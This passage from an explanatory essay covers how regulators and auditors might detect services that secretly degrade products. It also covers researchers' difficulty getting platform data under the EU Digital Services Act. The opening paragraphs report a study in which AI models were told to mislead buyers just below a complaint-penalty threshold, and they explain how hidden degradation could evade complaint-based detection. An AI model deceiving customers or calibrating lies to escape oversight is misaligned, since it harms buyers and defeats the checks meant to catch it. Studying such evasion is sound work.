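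Some sellers would try to keep their lying just below the level that triggers the penalty. If 30 percent of misled buyers complained, a seller could mislead 10 percent of its buyers without penalty. But when the researchers told models to stay just below the tolerated level, the models misjudged it so badly that between 47 and 77 percent of the features they added were false, and the models' reputations collapsed.

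The study tested false claims about products, and the method would be much weaker against hidden reductions in quality. If fewer than 7.5 percent of misled buyers complained, as seems likely with a hidden delay, a seller could deceive every buyer without penalty. The marketplace also uses its more honest sellers to estimate the normal level of mistaken complaints, so if most sellers degraded their products, it could treat the resulting complaints as normal.

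### Letting auditors see the records

Auditors with access to a company's experiments would not have to rely on complaints. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act already offers some access of this kind by letting approved researchers request internal data from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists A/B test results among the data researchers can request. A company cannot automatically refuse for commercial reasons, although a regulator may impose stricter security conditions to protect the company's secrets.

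Researchers have found this access very hard to get. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe their team's application for TikTok data to study paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the EU's application portal opened. Ireland's regulator rejected the application the following February, finding fault on five of seven points. The team had failed to prove that its members were researchers because their documents were not in one of the regulator's official languages.

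Goanta and Iamnitchi accept that such sensitive data needs strict safeguards. They advise future applicants to treat the request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers and security staff from the start. The advice is sensible, but it favors large universities over small groups that might notice a problem first.

Regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that no researcher had obtained any data by then. In September, the social scientist Katrin Weller said in a talk that regulators had still approved none of the applications, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in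 Search* (2026).

Earlier that month, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using this access to investigate Google's AI summaries. AlgorithmWatch may have applied for data but not received any, which would explain why the accounts differ. Either way, nobody appears to have used Article 40 to look for hidden degradation.

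The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August, so the extra duties under these rules will apply to it from January 2027. The duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, but Vermeulen and Lemoine say it is unsettled whether the duties also cover conversations that don't search the web. They argue that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

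Applicants must also connect their research to a *systemic risk*, such as harm to elections, public health or fundamental rights. The Act's list of rights includes a high level of consumer protection, so a hidden slowdown that pushed millions of people into subscriptions might qualify. A regulator might still decide that a small monthly loss per person is not serious enough.

Access is also useless if the records don't exist. Under the Commission's regulation, a company can say it can't provide data it doesn't have. A better rule would require companies to log every change an optimizer tries on users, including the score it used, the effect on quality and the name of anyone who approved the change. Storing the logs would cost little compared with running the experiments. Companies would object mainly that rivals might learn their methods and that customers' lawyers could demand the logs.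 Giving auditors confidential access would help with the first objection. The second is partly a reason to keep the logs, since customers who lost money may have no other way to prove it.
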